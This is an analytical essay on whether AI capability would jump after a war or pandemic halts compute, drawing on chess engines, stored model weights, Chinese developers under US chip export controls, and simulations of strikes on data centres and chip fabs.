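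The original 45-minute run used less than a ten-millionth of the compute in a run of 10^26 operations. The contest shows that small groups can keep producing promising ideas on hardware like this, but it is much weaker evidence of how many of those ideas would improve the first large model trained after a stall.

### Chess programs on old computers

Chess offers a direct test of whether newer algorithms can work on older computers. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with hundreds of specially made chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by the astronomer Michael Hippke, estimates that Stockfish, a free modern chess program, would reach the same playing strength on an ordinary home computer from 1994. The better algorithms were equivalent to roughly a hundredfold increase in computing power.

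In this sense, people had owned machines capable of beating the world chess champion three years before anyone did it, and lacked only the program. A later test by Hippke ran an old program on new hardware. It was much stronger than it had been in the 1990s, but still far weaker than a modern program on the same machine. New hardware and new ideas both mattered a lot. This fits a 2013 survey by Katja Grace, which found that across six areas of computing, including chess, better algorithms had contributed between half as much and about as much as better hardware.

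This is encouraging for anyone hoping to do more with a depleted stock of chips, but Stockfish's developers did not have to discover its methods on a 1994 computer. Since 2013, volunteers have lent their computers to test proposed changes, often by playing versions of the program against each other tens of thousands of times. Most changes make too small a difference to detect in a few hundred games. A programmer with only one old machine would therefore have struggled to develop the program, even though the machine could easily run the finished version.

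Chess is also simpler than language. A game has a clear winner, and the version of Stockfish that Hippke tested needed no training, only time to search through possible moves, while a large language model must first be trained, which may take months on thousands of chips. Chess shows that old hardware can have a great deal of unused potential, but not how much of it AI developers would find during a stall.

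### What it costs to find out whether an idea works

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, mostly on experiments and unreleased models. The final training runs of OpenAI's released models took a much smaller share. A developer with only enough chips to repeat its last big training run would therefore have far too few to continue its research at the old pace.

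Some experiments need little hardware. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight chips of a type that Nvidia introduced in 2017. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett traced the history of 36 improvements in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed on no more than eight H100s, or with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2. Barnett concluded that a cap on compute would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

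But this count gives small and large improvements equal weight. If Josephson and Gundlach are right that most of the gains came from a few methods that need scale, a world limited to small machines could lose far more than half of the benefit while keeping half of the ideas. Barnett also found that the compute used for the more demanding improvements had been doubling every year.

Researchers can partly make up for missing experiments with judgement. They can test an idea at several small scales and extrapolate the results, as Gundlach and colleagues did. Josephson reports Tom Davidson's argument that progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs, which suggests that researchers learn enough from smaller ones. Josephson replies that leading companies now call an experiment on hundreds of H100s small. Hardly anyone had that much compute a few years ago, and the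 same might be true after a catastrophe.

It is still unclear how well extra researchers can replace chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu compared how four leading AI developers divided their money between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024, as the relative costs changed. Staff and compute replaced each other fairly easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Survivors short of chips could keep finding ideas by hiring more people if the first result is right, but their research would nearly stop if the second is.

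*My picture of the present in AI* gives a somewhat pessimistic estimate for present-day companies. AI tools that let engineers work 1.6 times as fast are estimated to speed up overall progress by only 15–20%, partly because the engineers still have to wait for experiments. This is one person's judgement, but it fits what companies spend on experiments.

### What an untested idea is worth

Researchers working on small machines would keep some ideas that fail in large models and discard others that look useless in small models but work in large ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Discarding good ideas would be the worse mistake if the most valuable methods work only at large scale, because nobody would know to try them again once chips were available.

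The combined gain from many promising small-scale results could therefore be much smaller in large models. Suppose that during a stall researchers find ten ideas, each of which cuts the compute a small model needs by a factor of 1.3. If these gains multiplied fully, the total would be nearly 14-fold. If they combine as poorly as the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the total is about sixfold. If half of the ideas then fail in large models, it drops to about 2.4-fold. The failure rate is a guess, but the drop from 14 to 6 is based on a measured effect.

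The survivors would also need time to find out which half had failed. A company normally tests a new recipe in increasingly large runs before it commits most of its chips for months. After a stall, its staff would have years of untried ideas to sort through at once, with fewer chips for testing. They could save time by putting all the ideas into the first big run, but if that run failed, they might have to wait months to try again. A cautious developer would probably start with the old recipe and a few of the safest changes, so much of the algorithmic overhang would appear in its second or third large model instead of its first. A government that feared a rival might take the risk of trying all the ideas in its first large run.

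## Stored model weights: what they preserve and what running them takes

Survivors who still had the weights of a model from before the catastrophe, and enough working chips, could use it without repeating the months of computing that produced it, so they would not need to train anything at first.

### What a saved model contains

A saved model includes its weights, a description of the network's structure, and a vocabulary for turning text into tokens, the words and pieces of words the model reads and writes. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. The file takes up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The 4-bit version fits on one portable drive.

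Newer models can also match the quality of older ones with smaller files. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a model with 552 billion weights performed about as well after pretraining as DeepSeek's earlier model with 1.6 trillion. At 4 bits per weight, the newer model would take up about 276 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a single server with eight H100s.

Running a model also takes software. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists a few short commands that install a free program and start the model. The first command fetches the program from the internet, so survivors without a connection would also need saved copies of the program and the drivers for their chips.

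| Goal | What survivors need |
|---|---|
| Run the old model | Weights, software and chips with enough memory |
| Improve the old model | The same, plus training code, new data and several times as much memory |
| Finish an interrupted training run exactly | Weights, optimiser state, training code, the original data and settings |
| Train a replacement from nothing | Code, data and all the compute again |

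The optimiser state is a record the training program keeps for each weight to decide how far to adjust it next. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) explains that with AdamW, a common method, this record consists of two running averages and a more precise copy of the weight. At 32 bits each, these add 12 bytes per weight, or about 33 terabytes for a model of Kimi's size. 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* likewise says that training Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, meant managing tens of terabytes.

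Companies that release weights usually withhold the optimiser state, and often much else. Moonshot did not release all of K3's training data, its training pipeline or the reward models that scored its answers, according to 许 (2026), in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*. Training and testing K3 also took 51 million temporary simulated computers, on which the model practised using software. Outsiders could not repeat all of this training and testing from the weights alone.

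Survivors could still train the stored models further, even on another manufacturer's chips. The Shenzhen team continued training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the 1.6-trillion-weight model, on Huawei's Ascend chips. With a publicly available recipe, the chips did useful work at only 11.7% of their theoretical speed. The team raised this to 34.2% by dividing the work differently and rewriting much of the low-level code. The extra training raised the model's average score on planning and optimisation problems from 70% to 77%. Survivors with unfamiliar chips could probably do something similar, but without skilled programmers they might get only a third of the speed the team reached.

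### Stopping and restarting a training run

A catastrophe might also interrupt a model halfway through training. Mitra (2026), in *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, argues that the interruption costs nothing if the whole state survives. In a simple form of training, each step makes two updates:

new momentum = μ × old momentum + gradient

new weights = old weights − learning rate × new momentum

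The gradient is the change computed from the latest batch of data, and μ sets how much of the earlier changes to carry over. Neither line depends on the date. If the program restores the weights, the momentum and its place in the learning-rate schedule, the next step is the one it would have taken without the interruption, except that the data may come in a different order.

Mitra tested this with gaps modelled on satellites losing solar power in the Earth's shadow, typically for about half an hour. A small GPT-2 language model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 24.86 with or without gaps when the full state survived. When Mitra discarded the optimiser state, perplexity rose to 25.61 with frequent short gaps and 25.21 with long ones, an increase of only 1–3%.

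In a second test, an image classifier scored 88.1% without gaps and 87.3% with them. Mitra attributes the difference to reshuffling the data after each gap. This seems plausible, since the same method scored 87.8% in another set of runs.

These were very small experiments, with three to five repetitions on a single chip. The mathematical argument applies to a gap of any length, but a developer returning after five years might have different chips, be missing data and have nobody who remembers the settings. The saved state of an unfinished run is also probably stored near the chips training it, so an attack on the data centre could destroy both.

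### Which weights would survive

If each copy of a file has the same independent chance q of being lost, the chance that at least one of n copies survives is 1 − q^n. Suppose a war destroys 80% of the places where people keep weights. A model with two copies has a 36% chance of surviving, while one with 20 copies has a 99% chance. Losses in a war would not be independent, since an enemy might attack every large data centre, but copies in homes, universities and neutral countries would improve the chance that at least one survives.

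Moonshot put K3.1 Pro's weights on a public website in November 2026 so that others could run the model independently, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. Each company that runs it keeps a copy. But few private individuals would store a 1.4-terabyte file they cannot run, so copies of smaller, weaker models probably exist in many more places.

Developers don't normally publish where they keep closed weights. A popular closed model has to be in every data centre that runs it for users, so it may exist at more sites than its secrecy suggests. But the stored copies may be encrypted, and losing the keys would make them useless. Unreleased models are probably more vulnerable, since a developer might keep them at only one or two sites.

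Losing every closed model would currently set capabilities back by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a combined index of AI tests. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

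The real gap may be wider. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and 问舟 reports that K3.1 Pro ranked only 13th among all models in a test based on real users' tasks. Still, in the earlier example where scores rose 10 points a year, a gap of three or four months would mean restarting from about 97 instead of 100.

Stored weights should outlast most stalls in development. Manufacturers rate archival tape for about 30 years in a cool, dry room. Flash drives are less dependable. A worn one may start to lose data after a year or so without power, so someone would need to keep making fresh copies.

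A nuclear war would threaten computers more than stored model weights, so survivors might have plenty of copies of a model but few machines to run it on. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which causes surges in long cables and can damage power grids and equipment plugged into them. An American test over the Pacific in 1962 put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Engineers disagree about how much of a modern grid such a pulse would disable. But the pulse would be far too weak to erase magnetic tape, and an unplugged drive would be safer than a server connected to the mains.

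### What a thousand chips could run

Moonshot has not disclosed how much text or how many chips it used to pretrain K3, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro makes a better example. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, reports that the model uses 49 billion weights for each token and that pretraining took 33 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token, and running the model takes two:

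- pretraining: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = about 10^25 operations
- running: 2 × 49 billion = about 10^11 operations per token

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in theory. Suppose that it reaches 34% of this speed in training, as the Shenzhen team's chips did, and 10% when running a model, which is usually less efficient. DeepSeek keeps most of the weights at 4 bits, so the model takes up a little over 0.8 terabytes and fits on 16 H100s with room for the text it is working on. Each chip would produce about 1,000 tokens a second. If one task needs 50 tokens a second, a surviving cluster could do the following:

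| | 16 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model | 1 | 62 |
| Tasks at once | About 320 | About 20,000 |
| Time to repeat the pretraining | About 56 years | About 11 months |

The running speed is a guess and could be off by several times, especially for tasks that involve long documents. The pretraining time leaves out later training and failed experiments. But the contrast is large enough that these errors would not eliminate it. Sixteen H100s, with cooling, need roughly 25 kilowatts, which a medium-sized diesel generator can supply.

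A thousand chips could also train a new model, though a less capable one. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining budget of about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together have roughly the computing power of 1,000 H100s. The resulting model uses 33 billion weights for each token.

This is hardware overhang in the older sense used by Sandberg, Shulman and Bostrom, except that they had in mind a new system, whereas people were already running many copies of the stored model before the catastrophe.

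### A floor under capabilities

If stored weights survive, developers can return to at least the old level of capability as soon as they have chips and power. After a pandemic that left data centres idle, this might take only days. People who had lived without AI for two years would notice an enormous change, but it would not be a restart jump, because the model would be no better than before.

Developers could use stored work to get slightly above that floor, either by finishing an interrupted training run or by releasing a model they had trained but never published. Releasing an unpublished model would surprise the public, but it would not be a true restart jump, since the model already existed.

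Developers could also give an old model more training. According to Moonshot's Kimi blog, K3.1 Pro is a version of K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. It scored 61% on the company's test of long coding tasks, up from 56% for K3. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about three months after releasing K3's weights.

A developer with surviving chips could make this kind of improvement without repeating pretraining. Moonshot, however, still had its staff, data and simulated computers, which a developer might lack after a catastrophe. The gains could lift the first model after a restart above the old record, but they would not bring developers closer to full catch-up, because the same gains would have come within months without the catastrophe.

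### Stored models as researchers

Larger gains are possible if the old model helps discover better methods. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models were helping with this work by spring 2026. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly exaggerates the productivity gain.

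Anthropic also asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was achieving a 52-fold speedup. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. This work takes little hardware, so it could continue on a few surviving chips. But the speedup depends on how inefficient the program was to begin with, and a real training run would have much less room for improvement.

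In a more open-ended test, Claude agents investigated how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the starting performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But humans chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Survivors who could test ideas only on small models would have the same problem with transfer.

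Models were weaker at judging what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked what Claude would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. If a pandemic killed the best researchers, stored models could take over much of their coding but would probably replace less of their judgement.

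Survivors might not need closed weights for this. By Raschka's measure, the best open model in December 2026 matched a closed model from about the start of September. The open model could probably give survivors help roughly as good as Anthropic's staff had in the spring, though a combined test score is an imperfect measure of research ability.

Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) cites very speculative estimates that automating all software research would make it 2 to 20 times as fast at first. The research workforce at each leading company could grow from a few hundred people to the equivalent of millions. Developers would still need about three months to train each new leading model, and longer if experiments delayed them.

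If most data centres were destroyed, a shortage of chips for experiments would badly slow AI research. Survivors with 1,000 H100s who used half to run DeepSeek-V4-Pro could work on about 10,000 research tasks at once, with 500 chips left to test the results. At the same training speed as before, those 500 chips would need about 19 years for a run of 10^26 operations. Anthropic says a sudden loss of compute or electricity could dramatically slow AI progress.

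A pandemic that left a million H100s idle would be very different. Half of them could run about 10 million research tasks, and the other half could complete the same large training run in about a week. Stored models could make up for some of the missing researchers, and developers could test ideas at full scale before choosing which to use. This seems the most plausible way that stored weights might contribute to a restart jump. It depends on enough people surviving to maintain the power supply and replace broken parts, and on somebody deciding to use so many chips for research when hospitals and employers also wanted them.

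### Help with rebuilding chip factories

Stored models could also help to design chips and rebuild fabs, but the gains would arrive more slowly. Forethought estimates that a new chip technology takes many months to reach production, even in existing factories. It also reports interviews in which people guessed that an AI chip designer thinking 100 times as fast as a human might raise computing power per dollar by a factor of 1.5 to 4 within a year. New designs couldn't be manufactured without a working fab, but they could accumulate during a long stall. The first new chips could then be better than the old ones, if the rebuilt fabs were good enough to make them.

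Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up only part of a job. If a model does a share p of the work s times as fast, the new total is:

new time = old time × (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose a replacement fab would take five years to build, and 30% of that time is design, planning, paperwork and problem-solving, all of which a model can help with. If the model makes that work ten times as fast, the fab takes about 3.7 years. If the model makes it instantaneous, the fab still takes 3.5 years, because people have to pour concrete and wait for machines.

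The 30% figure is invented, and the true share might be larger if inexperienced staff spent years working out why their chips failed. A model could help them search manuals and interpret measurements, but it would not have learned what TSMC's engineers knew and never wrote down. The new staff would have to rediscover that through trial production.

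## Observed shortages: Chinese developers under chip export controls

Chinese AI developers have spent four years with fewer and worse chips than they wanted because the United States restricts sales of the best ones to China. They kept their staff, their electricity and most of their funding, so the shock was far milder than a war or pandemic. But it is the closest real case of developers losing access to hardware against their will while continuing their research. Some of them have since obtained better chips, so it is possible to check whether their models' capabilities jumped.

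### Four years of controls

The US government introduced the controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Nvidia responded with weaker chips for the Chinese market. The H800 exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the H100 did. The later H20 kept the H100's fast connections but calculated much more slowly. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the US stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later.

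A larger opening came in January 2026, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The H200 is from the same Hopper generation as the H100 but has more memory. An official told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company could apparently buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

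By then the Chinese government was also limiting imports, to make its companies less dependent on American technology. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to late October, then stopped shipping them. Several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval.

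The US closed another route in the same month by requiring sellers to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to foreign data centres that do a significant amount of computing for Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

### DeepSeek's eleven-fold saving

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known model from the years of shortage. Josephson reports that its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on H100s, 11 times as many. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so its run must have lasted about eight weeks.

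Josephson attributes the saving to three methods. Mixture of experts divides a network into many parts and uses only a few for each token. Multi-head latent attention compresses the data the model has to store about the text it is processing. Mixed-precision training does many calculations with less precise numbers, which is faster.

Mixture of experts probably explains nearly all of the difference. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, whereas Llama uses all 405 billion. Their training texts were about equally long. At six operations per active weight per token, the totals are:

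- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = about 3.3 × 10^24 operations
- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = about 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Training Llama took 11.5 times as many operations, almost the same as the ratio of chip-hours, so both companies got about the same amount of work from each chip-hour. DeepSeek's other engineering may therefore have done little more than make up for the H800's slow connections.

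Google researchers had published a version of mixture of experts for language models in 2017, before the controls, and Meta chose a plainer design. The shortage may have given DeepSeek a stronger reason to make the method work in a very large model, but the method would have saved money even without the shortage. The chip-hours also leave out all the experiments before the final run. Josephson says DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at scale, so survivors with only a few small machines might never have found them.

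DeepSeek then trained V3 to reason at length and released the result as R1 in January 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks the timing helped because companies had only just started this kind of training. It still took little compute, so a shortage of chips mattered less than it would later.

### How far behind they are

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. To stay a constant distance behind, Chinese developers had to improve as fast as the leaders, although only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power is in China.

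The size of the gap depends heavily on who chooses the tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April. On the tests DeepSeek had reported, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own tests, some of which were not public, it was about eight months behind.

| Model | Date | Estimated lag | Basis |
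|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | Raschka, combined index |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 2 months | Tests chosen by DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 8 months | Tests chosen by CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days | Raschka, combined index |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 6 months | thezvi, preliminary score on Epoch AI's index |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days | Raschka, combined index |

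Raschka measures each lag on the day the weights became public, so the three figures are comparable. Between R1 and K3.1 Pro, the lag shrank by 66 days over 653 days. The best Chinese open models thus covered about 719 days of American progress in that time, so they were catching up, but slowly, moving 10% faster than the leaders. The lag is also smallest on release day, since it grows every day until the developer's next release.

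### When better chips arrived

If four years of restrictions had left Chinese developers with a store of good ideas they lacked the chips to use, their models should have improved abruptly once they got better chips. Several seem to have done so in 2026.

The evidence comes from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a study of published weights from November. Before training, a program fills a model with random numbers that depend on a starting value, called the seed, and on the type of chip. Traces of these numbers remain in the finished weights, so Unemployment Labs could search for the combination of seed and chip that reproduced them. The method identified the correct chip for each of 24 models whose developers had named their chips.

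| Developer | Last model started on Hopper chips | First model started on Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4, April 2026 |
| Moonshot | K2.5, January 2026 | K3, July 2026 |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 |

Blackwell is the generation after Hopper, and nobody has reported a US licence to export it to China. The study identifies the chip on which a developer created the model, and the developer probably trained the model on the same chip. It does not show where the chip was or how the developer got access to it.

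DeepSeek did not catch up after the switch. thezvi puts it roughly eight months behind at the time of R1, and CAISI found the same gap for V4-Pro. But DeepSeek's computing power grew only modestly. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro used 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, about as many chips as V3, though each was more than twice as powerful. Pretraining took about 10^25 operations, three times as many as V3, while the world's stock of AI compute grew about fivefold in the same 16 months.

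Moonshot's progress looks more like a jump. CAISI judged its Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, to be only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes K3, which came after the switch to Blackwell, as "a noticeable jump" over earlier Chinese models on one combined index. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) drew a stronger conclusion, partly because K3 ranked so highly in user votes.

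But thezvi reports that K3's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. That is evidence against a large overhang, because a store of unused ideas should have lifted K3 above the line. The two findings are compatible, because a big step is normal when a developer releases its first entirely new large model in a year, even without better chips. K3 was probably such a model, since Moonshot was still building on its Hopper-era weights six weeks before K3 came out.

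K3's gains also had several sources. Moonshot says that new methods and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, its model of July 2025. Unemployment Labs estimates that K3 was trained on 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months, though this could easily be off by a factor of two or more. The estimate implies a little over 10^25 operations, roughly four times the 3 × 10^24 or so used for K2. Together, the two gains give K3 about ten times the effective compute of K2, with somewhat more of the increase coming from hardware than from methods.

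thezvi thinks Moonshot also trained K3 partly on the answers of Anthropic's Claude models, and quotes an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind, with the later training closer. One would expect this pattern if a chip shortage held back pretraining and copying helped with the later training.

K3's weak points also fit this explanation. In a test by British and American government testers (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), K3 scored 32% at writing attacks on a web browser's software, against an average of 76% for the leading American models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. Claude often refuses to help with such attacks, so Moonshot would have had few answers to copy. Alternatively, K3 may simply be worse at hard reasoning.

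Developers without Blackwell chips are a useful comparison, and they seem to have kept up. The newest Zhipu models that Unemployment Labs could read were all started on Hopper chips. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 helped to shrink the gap between Chinese and American models from 9% in May to a record 6% in June, before K3 existed. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that its successor, GLM-5.3, was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills in October. Zhipu might have finished its models on something better than Hopper chips, which weakens the comparison. Still, if new chips had released a large overhang, Moonshot and DeepSeek should have moved well ahead of Zhipu.

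### How long new chips take to matter

Unemployment Labs estimates that most of these training runs took two to three months. K3's knowledge reportedly ends in early 2026 and Moonshot announced it in July, so about half a year passed between collecting the last training text and announcing the model. MiniMax released its last Hopper model in April and its first Blackwell model in June. The second run probably took at least two months, so MiniMax would have had its new chips by about the time it released the older model. None of the four developers has said when its first Blackwells arrived, so the full delay between receiving the chips and releasing a model could be longer.

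The licensed H200s have had too little time to show an effect. A developer who received them in August and immediately began a large run could hardly have released the resulting model before the end of the year. It would also be hard to tell that the model was trained on H200s, because they leave the same traces as older Hopper chips. Even so, a company with 10,000 H200s could train a model similar to K3, which probably took the equivalent of 4,000 to 6,000 H100s, if it did not need the chips to serve customers.

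The chips in Hong Kong are a real hardware overhang. They exist, Chinese companies want them, and only a government's permission is missing. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 600,000 of them equal about 30% of all the AI computing power that had ended up in China by the end of 2025. If Beijing released them and the ten approved companies took equal shares, each would get 60,000. In three months, at 35% of their theoretical speed, these could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, 16 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining. By the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, the extra compute alone would be worth:

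0.168 × ln(16) = 0.47 points of capability

At the recent pace of the best models, that is about ten months of progress in a single release. The companies would first need buildings and power, and they would probably use many of the chips to serve customers. But a pandemic that left new chips in warehouses could create the same opportunity.

### Differences from a worldwide stall

Chinese developers always had some chips, since they bought weakened Nvidia models legally and could turn to Chinese manufacturers. Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips, and Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the model. Developers who lost all their suppliers would do worse during the stall. They might also jump further afterwards, because they would have more untried ideas to apply at once than Chinese developers, who could try out many of theirs as they went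 along.

Smuggling and renting both added to Chinese developers' supply of chips. US officials say that Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). Unemployment Labs cites a report of about 36,000 Blackwells being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, at least 12 times as many as its best estimate for K3. After a worldwide loss of fabs, developers could still rent surviving chips from one another, but the total would not grow. Because some of the Chinese supply was hidden, it is also hard to tell when developers got their chips. If a company got good chips a few at a time over two years, its models would improve gradually, even if getting the chips all at once would have caused a jump. The Chinese record therefore probably understates the jump that a sudden delivery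 could cause.

By contrast, copying from foreign models makes progress under scarcity look easier than it would be if nobody were ahead. It can also make new chips look more powerful than they are, since Moonshot had better models to copy at about the time it got Blackwell chips. Survivors of a catastrophe would have only stored models to copy.

Foreign companies also kept testing new methods on very large machines and sometimes published them. A Chinese developer who got more chips in 2026 could adopt a method that someone else had already tried at that scale. After a worldwide stall, nobody would have tried it, so developers would probably progress less during the stall, and gain less at first after it, than China's experience suggests.

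However, a jump is harder to recognise while the frontier is moving. A Chinese model can be far better than its predecessor and still be eight months behind, because American models have also improved. After a worldwide stall, the best existing model would still be an old one, and a new model would need only a small improvement to beat it.

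## Simulations of destroyed data centres and fabs

Export controls made good chips scarce for Chinese developers but did not destroy any. Estimates of the effects of physical destruction come from simulations. The most detailed is a 2026 model of military strikes on AI compute in the United States and China. The modellers were testing a proposal for deterrence in which each country threatens to sabotage the other's AI projects so that neither races towards superintelligence. Such threats work only if sabotage can stop a project. The modellers concluded that even very large attacks on compute would delay a project by roughly one to five years.

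### How the strike model works

The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a milestone and express it as an amount of effective compute. The milestones include an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, and superintelligence.
2. Forecast each country's compute. The modellers take a published forecast of global growth and divide it up using Epoch AI's data. They start China at about 14% of the total and lower this to 9% by the time of the strike, because they expect the United States to block some imports, smuggling and rentals.
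3. Estimate how fast methods improve, using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Compute pays for experiments and runs the AI systems that help with research, so a developer who loses chips also finds better methods more slowly.
4. Remove some of the compute, run the forecast again and compare the dates. The difference is the delay.

| Case | Loss | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 50–90% of existing compute, once | Very small |
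| Fabs | Probably over 90% of new chips, for years | Nearly ten times as long at its peak, but much shorter if the fabs are lost late |
| Both | Both of the above | Not much longer at its peak, but fades more slowly |
| Continuing destruction | Both, then 90% of new compute every month | The longest |

In none of these cases did an attack in the last year before superintelligence delay it by more than three years.

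### Why losing data centres costs so little time

Most of the chips that developers will own in two years don't exist yet. Suppose again that the stock is 100 units and would have grown 2.6-fold a year. A war destroys 90 units, but the fabs keep delivering on schedule. The stock then stays 90 units below its old path, and the delay in reaching any given stock is:

delay in years = ln(1 + 90/target) / ln(2.6)

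Developers who need 120 units get them about seven months late, while those who need 676 wait less than two extra months because the 90 missing units are a small share of that total.

The next table adds the other cases. When the fabs are lost, production of new chips falls by 90% and then grows at the old rate from that lower level, as a crude stand-in for rebuilding.

| Units needed | Reached without a war after | Delay: data centres lost | Delay: fabs lost | Delay: both lost | Delay: continuing destruction |
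|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2 months | 7 months | 12 months | 29 months | 57 months |
| 260 | 1 year | 4 months | 24 months | 29 months | 57 months |
| 676 | 2 years | 2 months | 27 months | 29 months | 58 months |

These figures count only chips, not research, so they are not the strike model's own results, but they follow a similar pattern. The first row resembles an attack just before a milestone, when developers already own nearly all the chips they need. Losing the fabs then delays them by 12 months instead of 27, which is why fab losses matter less as the installed stock grows. If the data centres are destroyed too, developers depend on new chips again, and losing the fabs delays them as much as it would have earlier.

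Continuing destruction is worse because it removes most of the few chips that the remaining fabs still make. The modellers also note that compute has diminishing returns in research, so losing the first chips does the least harm. After 90 of 100 units are destroyed, destroying nine of the remaining ten removes far less hardware but has the same proportional effect.

In the table, developers nearly catch up if they lose only data centres. They reach the first target seven months late but the last less than two months late, so their compute is growing faster than it would have without the war. If they lose only the fabs, they fall further behind. If they lose both, they stay 29 months behind, so growth resumes at its old pace from a lower level. In a deliberate pause, by contrast, installed compute would keep growing, as it does in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of AI restraint.

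### Where the three-year ceiling comes from

Based on chip counts alone, continuing destruction would cause a delay of nearly five years. The strike model gives a lower maximum delay for late attacks because it includes AI systems that improve AI. By the last year before superintelligence, such systems would be doing much of the research, and better methods could make up for many of the missing chips.

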